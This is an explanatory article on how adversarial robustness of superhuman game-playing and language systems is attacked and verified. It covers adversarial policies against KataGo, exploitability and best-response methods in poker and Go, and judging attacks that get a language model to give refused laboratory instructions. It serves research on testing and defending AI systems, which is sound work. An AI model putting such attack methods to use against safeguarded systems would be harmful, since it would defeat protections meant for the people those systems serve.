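# Adversarial robustness of superhuman game-playing and language systems, and how it is verified

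## What it means to attack a superhuman system and to check the result

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system holds up when someone is trying to make it fail. Research on it began with fairly simple programs, such as spam filters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early attacks on these filters to 2004. It also records that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, by computing which changes to an input would most alter the output. Since then, AI systems have become superhuman at a number of tasks, meaning they do better than the best humans under normal conditions. Those conditions do not include an opponent who has studied the system for weaknesses, so a superhuman record does not show how well the system would hold up against one.

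The best-known case comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, strong enough to outplay every professional, yet it lost to human amateurs. In the field's vocabulary, KataGo was the victim, the system under attack, and the program that beat it was the adversary. The adversary's strategy was an adversarial policy: it used only legal moves and was trained to make one particular opponent fail rather than to play well in general.

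### Average-case performance and robustness

Average-case performance is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. In principle, it is easy to measure by scoring the system on a few hundred or a few thousand randomly drawn situations and taking the mean. Robustness is how well the system does in the worst situation an attacker can bring about within stated limits. For an image classifier, the attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by only a small amount. The tester then has to find the most damaging allowed change to each picture, and random sampling is a poor way to find it.

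*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses a numerical example to show how poorly random testing measures robustness to attack. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. That failure rate is fine for users who meet situations at random, but an attacker can choose the situation, and one who finds the failing input and can reproduce it will cause a failure every time.

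Go has no obvious counterpart to a small change in a pixel, so defining a robust Go program takes some work. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard that also applies to other systems. A system is "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few decisions and without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally have done substantially better. This standard is demanding because a system must be superhuman all the time to meet it. It also seems close to what people assume when they hear that a machine is better than the champions.

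### Where language models are superhuman, and where they are not

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce their own, are harder to classify as superhuman than Go programs because they have no single task. In some mathematics they are now clearly ahead of people. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, found while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In forecasting, the best programs are now roughly level with the best people. Models also write much faster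 than any person and cover more subjects than anyone could study in a lifetime.

Language models do less well at ordinary office work than their benchmark scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models' successors and four other models, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues give some reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and these results. Test makers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than against people, they favor tasks that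 are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test.

Each use of "superhuman" should therefore name a task. A person judging a language model's answer may know more than the model about the subject of one paragraph and much less about the next, and may not be able to tell which is which.

### Games, self-play and search

The theory is clearest for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy gives the probability of each move in every situation a player could face. Every finite game of this kind has a value, which is the average payoff a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. Chess and Go each have a value, though nobody knows what it is.

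Modern Go programs learn by self-play, which is training on games against copies of oneself. KataGo follows the recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. At its center is a neural network with two main outputs. One is a probability for each possible next move, and the other is an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a search, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

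1. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree, preferring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried.
2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and asks the network for an evaluation.
3. It updates the averages along the path and starts again from the top.

At the end of a search, the program favors the move it has explored most. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the outcome of the search and its win estimate matches the result of the game. The cycle then repeats, with the improved network guiding the search.

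A program's playing strength is adjusted mainly through its number of visits, which is the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional with no search, ranks among the top 500 humans with 8 visits, and is superhuman beyond 128. With 512 visits, it stands more than 600 rating points above the world's top player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games. These estimates assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. This assumption can fail, since amateurs have beaten the program that beat KataGo.

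Another way to test robustness is to vary how much a system searches. Tseng and colleagues ask how quickly a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim gets more computation per move. A system that uses the extra computation to correct its mistakes is more robust than one that still repeats them.

Self-play can fail to produce robust players when strategies are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, a naive learner that always switches to whatever beats its current strategy will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. There was still a reasonable argument that self-play should produce robust players without any special effort. The learner faces an opponent who is trying to beat it in every game, and idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.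 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues also argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would confine the cycling problem to the early stages of training. Wang and colleagues read their own result as evidence against that claim, and it's hard to see another way to read it.

### Threat models and access

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, allowed actions and resources. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could rewrite the victim's weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training.

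In another attack on KataGo, in 2022, Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues made the program play badly by adding two carefully chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Their own adversary can only place stones or pass. Both attacks found errors in KataGo, but only the one by Wang and colleagues is something an opponent could do in a normal game.

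An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack worked. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models or goals. If attacks on one system have a 90% success rate when attackers may try a thousand times, and attacks on another have a 20% rate when attackers get one attempt, we can't tell from these rates which system is safer.

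An attacker's options depend on their access to the system. In NIST's scheme, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs, as any chatbot user can. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. In the Go experiments, "gray-box" means more narrowly that the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access and must, for example, develop an attack on another system and hope that it transfers.

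Researchers often prefer to test in the white-box setting, even when real attackers will have less access, because a system that withstands attackers who know everything about it will also withstand those who know less. The reverse does not follow. Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, is that a defender should assume the method is public and keep only a replaceable key secret, since a defense that works only because nobody has examined it may fail once somebody does.

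### Best response and exploitability

In a zero-sum game it is possible to say exactly how bad the worst case is. Fix the victim's strategy. The best response is the strategy that does as well as possible against that one opponent. Exploitability is how much the best response wins beyond the value of the game:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the victim's strategy, σ ranges over every strategy an opponent could use, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average payoff, and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

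In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. The table shows how much each victim move contributes to the opponent's average payoff when the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Victim's rock (1/2) | Victim's paper (1/4) | Victim's scissors (1/4) | Opponent's average per game |
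|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of these rows, so no strategy does better against the victim than always playing paper. The victim's exploitability is therefore 0.25 per game. A player who chooses each move at random with probability one third has an exploitability of 0.

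A player can win a tournament while being more exploitable than players who finish below it. In a contest full of people who always play scissors, the rock-heavy player gains 0.25 per game and finishes first, while the balanced player breaks even, although only the rock-heavy player has a weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because, in games with hidden information, testing against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs that happen to exploit those opponents' flaws.

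The formula includes the value of the game, which nobody knows for Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) remove this term by averaging a program's loss to a best response as first player and as second player. The game's value to the first player is the negative of its value to the second, so the two unknown values cancel.

Exploitability is a coarse measure in games that end only in a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Each loses every game to its best response, so the two have the same exploitability, even though the first is clearly better. They differ in how hard it is to find the winning line, so researchers also report how much computing time or how many training games an attack took.

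### Why attacks are hard to find and hard to check

Attacks are hard to design because training has already removed the easy weaknesses. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games of self-play, so any simple trick that a copy of the network could find had probably been found and trained away. Developers of language models likewise train against the attacks they know about. The attacker has to look for the remaining weaknesses in a space far too large to search exhaustively. Go has roughly 10<sup>170</sup> decision points, and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10<sup>500</sup> different messages of a hundred fragments.

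Two things help the attacker. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go system must have weaknesses somewhere. The victim's strategy is also usually fixed, so only the attacker is learning, and it can use ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

Verification is difficult because the judge has to recognize an error made by a system that may know more than the judge does. This is easier in Go because the rules decide who won. But a win alone does not establish an attack, since the winner might just be a stronger player. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and that third player beats the adversary. Amateurs served as the third player, and they beat the adversary.

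Mathematicians can check a formal proof from a system more capable than they are, even if no one can follow the argument, because checking a step takes far less ability than finding it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts that Alpöge tried to turn the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis into something people could read and gave up on a text of more than 250,000 pages. Yet within a day independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof checkers.

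Most tasks people give language models have no score or proof checker to verify the result. If an attack gets a model to give detailed laboratory instructions it should have refused to provide, whether the attack did any harm depends partly on whether the instructions work. A judge without the expertise to tell may count fluent but wrong instructions as a success, or reject correct ones that look odd.

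### What a failed attack proves

One confirmed attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does. Exploitability is a maximum over all opponents, so the winnings of any particular opponent give only a lower bound on it. For example, a tester who tries only constant rock and constant scissors against the rock-heavy player gets 0 and −0.25, and might conclude that the player has no weakness. The player's exploitability is actually 0.25, which the tester would have found by trying constant paper.

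The result also has to be confirmed, because a single win with paper could be luck. Over 100 games, a player who always chooses paper should finish about 25 points ahead, with a standard deviation of about 8. A lead of about 25 is therefore good evidence that the strategy works, whereas a lead of 5 could still be luck.

Researchers usually say that their measurements of how much a system can be exploited are lower bounds. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and a set of neural networks trained to exploit it. In the three-player game, the exploiters won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had probably become harder to beat, but a better exploiter might have won more against the later versions. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different methods and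 keeps the best result. This tightens the lower bound but doesn't provide an upper bound, which requires calculating the best response exactly. That calculation is barely feasible for one common form of poker and hopeless for Go.

Failed attacks can be evidence that a system is robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and the only practical evidence for that is serious attempts that fail. How much a failure counts depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the system had a weakness. The failure of an attack redesigned after close study of the particular defense is therefore much stronger evidence than the failure of a standard attack built for another system, which shows little.

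Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate. Nobody can try every training method, so researchers can only measure the least compute any successful attack has used so far, which is an upper bound. Even before any attack, we know that a 50% win rate requires no more compute than the victim's own training, because repeating that training would produce an equally strong program that wins half the games. An incomplete search overstates the compute an attacker needs and understates how often an attacker could win, and both errors make the program look more robust than it is.

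## Poker programs and AlphaZero: measuring how much the best opponent could win

Researchers can calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would win from a program in one form of poker, heads-up limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of every bet. Before the deal, one player must put in a bet called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. Each player then receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one.

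Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in the big blind seat and 500 in the other, for an average of 750. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand from a weaker opponent.

### Walking the game tree

The calculation needs the victim's complete strategy, covering every hand it could hold at every point in the game. It also uses the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of deals and bets. The best response comes from working backward through this tree:

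1. Where a hand of poker ends, take the responder's payoff against each pair of cards the victim might hold. Weight it by the probability that the victim would have reached this point with those cards, and add up the results.
2. Where the responder has to act, keep the action with the highest value.
3. Where the victim acts or new cards appear, add up the values of the branches. The weights in step 1 already include the probabilities.

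The value computed at the start of the tree is the amount the best response wins on average from that seat. Exploitability is the average of this amount over both seats.

The responder cannot see the victim's cards, so step 2 has to pick a single action for all the hands the victim might hold. Suppose the responder has a king and the victim is equally likely to have an ace or a queen. The victim bets one chip into a pot of two, always with the ace and half the time with the queen. Calling loses one chip to the ace and wins three from the queen, so it is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 chips more than folding. The responder should therefore call, but should fold if the victim bluffs with the queen less than a third of the time. If the calculation mistakenly allowed a separate choice for each victim card, the responder would fold to the ace and call the queen, and the gain would come out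 as 0.75, three times what any real opponent could get.

Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states, so a program examining three billion per second would need ten years for one pass. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time to about a day. Their main idea was to walk a much smaller tree that records only what both players can see. At each point, they calculated the probabilities of the victim's possible hands once and reused them for all 1,326 hands the responder might hold. They estimated that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

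The other speedups come from the structure of poker. At a showdown only the ranking of the hands matters, so the program can sort them by strength and go down the list once instead of comparing every pair. Suits are interchangeable until the shared cards distinguish them, which shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5, provided the victim also treats equivalent suits alike. The remaining computation splits into 24,570 independent pieces that take about four and a half minutes each, so 72 processors can finish them in just over a day. These steps involve no approximation, so the answer is exact apart from rounding error.

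### Close matches between very exploitable programs

Johanson and colleagues applied the method to entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of the programs' developers. The top-ranked program in the main event, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 mbb per hand. Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, lost to Rockhopper by 3 mbb but was exploitable for only 135. Another program, PULPO, lost to Rockhopper by 9 and was exploitable for 399. Judged by match results alone, the three programs would have seemed nearly equal.

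The calculation also revealed a problem in how developers trained these programs. The full game was too large to solve, so they solved a simplified version, called an abstraction, in which the program treats similar hands as the same. Johanson and colleagues measured two programs repeatedly during training. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, while exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. A developer who could measure only the simplified game would have seen steady progress and kept training.

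### Solving limit hold'em

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) introduced Cepheus, a program that plays the full game almost perfectly. Cepheus learned through counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play. After each pass through the game, the algorithm calculates, for every decision, how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. This difference is the action's regret, and the algorithm shifts probability toward actions with positive regret. The version used for Cepheus never lets regret fall below zero, so an action that has long looked bad comes back into use as soon as it proves useful.

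The computation that Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe in an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each and filled 10.9 terabytes of disk. They then checked the result with the accelerated best-response calculation and found an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand.

That figure covers every possible opponent, including one who knows the whole strategy and never makes a mistake. To show how small it is, Bowling and colleagues imagine such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but the standard deviation from luck would be about 39,000, leaving about a 6% chance of losing overall. This is why they call the game "essentially" solved.

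Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose, but it doesn't mean the player wins as much as possible from weak opponents. Cepheus doesn't try to find and exploit a particular person's mistakes. It still won about 170 mbb per hand from visitors to its website, over more than 3.5 million hands. It won 87 mbb per hand against the best fifth of the regular players. Bowling and colleagues ranked people on half of their games and measured Cepheus's winnings on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't be counted as strong ones.

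Because Cepheus is a nearly perfect opponent, researchers could also compare how much each older program loses to Cepheus with how much it would lose to the best response to its own strategy.

| Program | Year | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to a best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
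| Hyperborean | 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0 | 0.986 |

Even an almost perfect player wins only a small part of what a best response could, because it doesn't adapt to the victim's particular errors. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer abstraction but removed the theoretical guarantee on the worst case. An ordinary match would not have revealed any of this, because over 100,000 hands luck alone gives a margin of error of 31 mbb, which is more than any program in the table loses to Cepheus.

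Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in a 2008 match, even though a best response could have won 235 mbb per hand against it, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent who did not know a program's full strategy in advance could win close to what a best response would. That seems right for a human opponent, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can run a copy of the program.

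### No-limit poker and local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The competition version has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, compared with about 10<sup>14</sup> in limit hold'em, so no program can search the whole game tree. The leading programs of the mid-2010s simplified the bets as well as the cards. They solved a game with a handful of bet sizes and, when an opponent bet some other amount, treated it as the closest size in that game.

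Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a simple attacker that plays real hands against a program and looks only one action ahead. It needs to be able to ask the program what it would do with any hand. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the victim could hold.
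2. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would have taken that action with it, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. It values a call by assuming that nobody bets again, and works out its chance of winning over every possible set of remaining shared cards.
4. For each bet it is considering, it adds up the probability that the victim would fold. It then recalculates its chance of winning against the hands with which the victim would stay in.
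5. It takes the action with the highest expected value, or folds if every other action would lose chips.

The value of a bet of size *a*, when the attacker has nothing to call, is

value = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the chance that the victim folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the victim calls. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the attacker has a 30% chance of winning. Checking, which means staying in without betting, is worth 30. If the attacker bets 100, the victim folds 60% of the time, and against the stronger hands that remain the attacker wins only 20% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44, so the attacker bluffs. The method has no rule about bluffing. It bluffs here because this victim folds too often.

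Local best response plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from the effect of luck in the deal. Lisý and Bowling reduced that effect by playing each of 50,000 deals twice, with the players switching seats. They tested the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier versions of Hyperborean. In its best configuration, local best response won 4,020 mbb per hand from Slumbot, 3,302 from Act1 and around 5,000 from each Hyperborean. Against a worst-case opponent, each of these programs would therefore lose at least four times as much as a player who folded every hand. In the competition itself, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb per hand.

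Most of the programs' losses came from how they simplified the cards, not the bets. The attacker won nearly as much, and in one case slightly more, when it used only bet sizes already in the Hyperborean programs' abstraction. Those programs still lost because they treated some hands as the same when they should have played them differently.

How much the attacker won depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set it up. When it could choose among 56 bets from the first round onward, it won 619 mbb from the 2013 Hyperborean. When it could only check or call in the first two rounds and had the same bets after that, it won 5,062 mbb, more than eight times as much. Testing only the first setup would therefore have underestimated how much an opponent could win. The attacker is greedy, so without the restriction it bets large amounts too early, before it has much information about the victim's cards.

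Local best response can also fail to find a winning strategy when one exists. Lisý and Bowling built a program that represented the cards in full detail but included only a few bet sizes. When attackers were limited to the same bet sizes, an exact calculation showed that a true best response would win 90 mbb per hand from this program, but local best response lost 536. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb per hand.

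### What beating professionals established

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists. It won by 147 mbb per hand, a large margin by professional standards and good evidence that it was superhuman.

The match is harder to interpret as a test of robustness. The professionals had 20 days and strong reasons to look for weaknesses, and they tried bet sizes that the program might handle badly. But each night Libratus computed better responses to unusual bets its opponents had been making, so a weakness they found one day could be gone the next. If we treat the professionals as attackers, their result shows only that exploitability is at least −147, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

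The figures for Slumbot and Hyperborean do not carry over to Libratus, because it recalculated its strategy for the later part of each hand in much finer detail during play. This recalculation probably removes many of the errors that local best response finds. In 2017, Matej Moravčík and colleagues tried the same attack on DeepStack, another program that recalculates during play, and the attacker lost. That is better evidence of robustness than a match against people, because the attacker had access to the program's strategy. It still doesn't give an upper bound on how much the best opponent could win, because the attacker can lose even to a beatable program, as it did in one case by 536 mbb.

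### Learning a best response

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again for the rest of the hand. This assumption works fairly well in poker but has no obvious equivalent in Go. Timbers and colleagues replaced the assumption with a neural network that learns from games against the fixed victim.

Their method, approximate best response, modifies the search in AlphaZero's search and training cycle. In ordinary self-play, the search chooses the opponent's moves as the learner would. Here, it takes the victim's moves from the victim's own policy, so it encounters the mistakes the victim tends to make and estimates how much can be gained from them. In games with hidden cards, each pass of the search also starts by drawing a hand for the victim, using exact probabilities based on the victim's actions so far.

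The learner's winnings are again a lower bound on how much the best opponent could win. The bound is valid even if the tester searches using only an imitation of the victim's policy, as long as the final games are against the real victim.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in seven small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They stopped a solver after ten rounds to produce unfinished strategies, and the learner found between 95% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. Against players who choose moves at random, it usually got at least 95% of the maximum possible. In chess it got only 90%, which is surprisingly low against random moves and suggests that the learner can fall well short of a best response in a large game.

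They also compared two strategies for Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. One always folds, and the other comes from a solver stopped after seven rounds. Their exploitabilities are almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the learner needed more training to exploit the second.

The learned attack can be compared with the hand-built one on Slumbot. Timbers and colleagues used a reconstruction of the 2016 program, made with data and advice from its developer, so the two attacks may have faced slightly different versions of the program.

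| Attack on Slumbot | Bets available | Rounds in which it could bet | Winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | None (fold or call only) | None | 522 |
| Local best response | 56 sizes | All four | 763 |
| Local best response | Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 4,020 |
| Local best response | 56 sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
| Approximate best response | Pot-sized or all-in | All four | 1,259 |

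The learned attack won more than the hand-built one, local best response, when neither had help from a rule about when to start betting. With that rule, local best response won about three times as much. Both attacks could have followed the strategy that won 4,020, or something close to it, but the learned attack did not find it. Slumbot's exploitability is therefore at least about 4,000. Against a crude player that calls half the time and otherwise raises at random, the learned attack won 47.9 big blinds per hand, compared with 24.4 for local best response.

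The method becomes impractical when a game has too much hidden information. In poker, the learner must track at most 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible starting arrangements, so no program can store a probability for each. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a model that generates plausible samples could replace the exact probabilities.

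In the best-known Stratego result, DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, won 84% of its games against expert human players on the online platform Gravon. Its training method is designed to produce an unexploitable strategy and provably does so in idealized conditions, but the same was true of self-play methods behind poker programs that turned out to be very exploitable. The 84% figure measures average performance against the people who happened to play. To find a lower bound on how much the best opponent could win, a tester would have to freeze DeepNash and train an opponent specifically against it. That opponent could work without exact probabilities for the hidden pieces, but its search would be weaker.

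### The AlphaZero replicas

In Go both players see the whole board, so hidden information is not an obstacle. Timbers and colleagues trained two replicas of AlphaZero. One learned to estimate the chance of winning from the final result of each game, as the original did, and the other learned from estimates made 25 steps later in the game. The second was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them.

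Each replica examined 800 positions before every move. To save computation, the learner's search modeled the victim using only the move probabilities from the victim's network, without running the victim's own search. At the end of training, the learner won roughly 20% of its games against the weaker replica and 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker replica was less exploitable, and that a developer who compared the two only by playing them against each other could deploy the more vulnerable one.

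Both figures are lower bounds, though, so the learner may have missed an equally serious weakness in the weaker replica. A change to the training schedule shows how much it could miss. Timbers and colleagues started the learner against a victim that examined only 1 position per move, then raised the number in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. A learner that loses every game early in training learns little about what works, and a victim with almost no search gives it some wins to learn from. They report win rates of around 90% with this schedule.

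Wang and colleagues, who attacked KataGo with a similar method, describe the same results in more detail. They report that the learner won 90% of games against the replica without search, and 65% when the replica examined 800 positions. The lower figure matters more because search makes these programs so strong. They estimate that with 800 positions the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The learner had trained for an eighth as many steps as the original AlphaZero and on far fewer chips than the replicas, so it is unlikely to have won just by becoming a better all-round player. But the replica was proprietary, so outside researchers could not play against it or look for the weakness themselves.

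## Chess, Go and forecasting: finding errors that a weaker judge can confirm

The rules of poker and Go decide who won, but in most subjects a grader has to compare a system's answer with an expert's, which is sometimes wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 of them right. Its initial score was lower because several other answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked those solutions, they found subtle errors in their own work, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

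The specialists could settle these disagreements because they could redo the calculations. Chandra and colleagues also asked for numerical answers, which are easy to compare. The same formula can be written in many ways, and a language model acting as judge might have introduced errors. But only disagreements prompted a second look, so if Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been marked correct.

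Even Astra's one failure is debatable. The problem asks for a differential equation whose solution matches a plotted curve, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended answer involves some play on the question's wording.

Grading is harder when nobody has solved the problem. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gives seven models 82 open problems in mathematics and physics and uses one of the seven, GLM-5.3, to grade all 574 submissions, including its own. On the physics calculations, GLM-5.3 solved 21 of 50 problems with web search, while Astra solved 49. A judge this much weaker will probably miss some subtle mistakes, even though checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

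A weaker judge can sometimes confirm an error without an answer key. One way is to build cases where the right answer is obvious. Another is to ask several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true at once.

### Go positions with an obvious answer

An amateur can often see that a particular stone makes no difference to a Go position, even when the position is too complicated for them to judge. Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from real games and added one or two useless stones inside territory that one side already controlled (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, 2022). The best move before the change should still be a good move afterward, so if a program plays a losing move instead, a much weaker player can see the error.

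To find such positions automatically, they used a second program as an examiner. This was KataGo with 800 visits per move, a much deeper search than any victim in the experiments used. The attack on a victim's choice of move has four steps:

1. Take a position in which the victim chooses a good move.
2. Look for stones that make no difference. A stone qualifies if adding it, without changing whose turn it is, moves the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points.
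3. Add one of these stones, or one of each color, and ask the victim for its move again.
4. Count a success if the new move lowers the examiner's estimate by at least 50 points while the victim's original move would still be good.

A second version of the attack targets the victim's estimate of who is winning. It succeeds if the added stones push that estimate at least 50 points away from the examiner's.

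The examiner could make the same mistake as the victim, especially when both are KataGo. Lan and colleagues therefore gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. The examiner evaluated the altered position once by its own search and once after playing the hinted move, and kept the better result. With the hint, the method can find errors even when the victim and examiner are the same program.

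An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, too many to examine with 800 visits each. A little arithmetic removes most of them. Write v for the victim's estimate, V for the examiner's, s for the original position and s′ for the altered one. In a successful attack on the estimate, v(s′) is at least 0.5 away from V(s′), and V(s′) is at most 0.1 away from V(s). It follows that

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

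The examiner has already computed V(s), so checking this condition takes only a quick call to the victim's network. Doing this first eliminates more than 99% of the candidates.

Without search, KataGo's network misjudged who was winning in almost all of the 99 games tested and recommended a losing move in about 92%. Search made the program harder to fool. The table gives results for 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, played against itself.

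| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a badly wrong estimate | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These rates are per game, and an attack counts as a success if even one altered position works, so KataGo may have handled nearly all of the altered positions correctly. The table also stops at 50 visits, well below the superhuman level, which Wang and colleagues put at more than 128. The rates dropped sharply between 25 and 50 visits, so they would probably be lower still at that level.

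Three amateur players then reviewed 100 of the examples. In 90% of them, the players could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless, and they agreed about the rest after some discussion. They recognized every losing move by a program without search, but only 70% of the losing moves by programs with search. Search helps a program avoid the most obvious blunders, so its remaining errors are harder for a person to see. If this trend continues, the examiner could still find errors in a stronger program, but human judges could confirm fewer of them.

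The judge can still be very weak. Lan and colleagues repeated the experiment with NoGo, a board game that has no human experts, and used an older search program as the judge. The victim had won all 1,000 of its games against this judge. In half of the 20 games they tested, the attack found an error that the judge could confirm.

### Does it matter if the position could never arise?

Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate moves has easier ways to win. They also point out that KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the current board, and in an altered position this history records a pointless move as KataGo's previous turn. A strong program would rarely make such a move, so the network has had little chance to learn from such histories.

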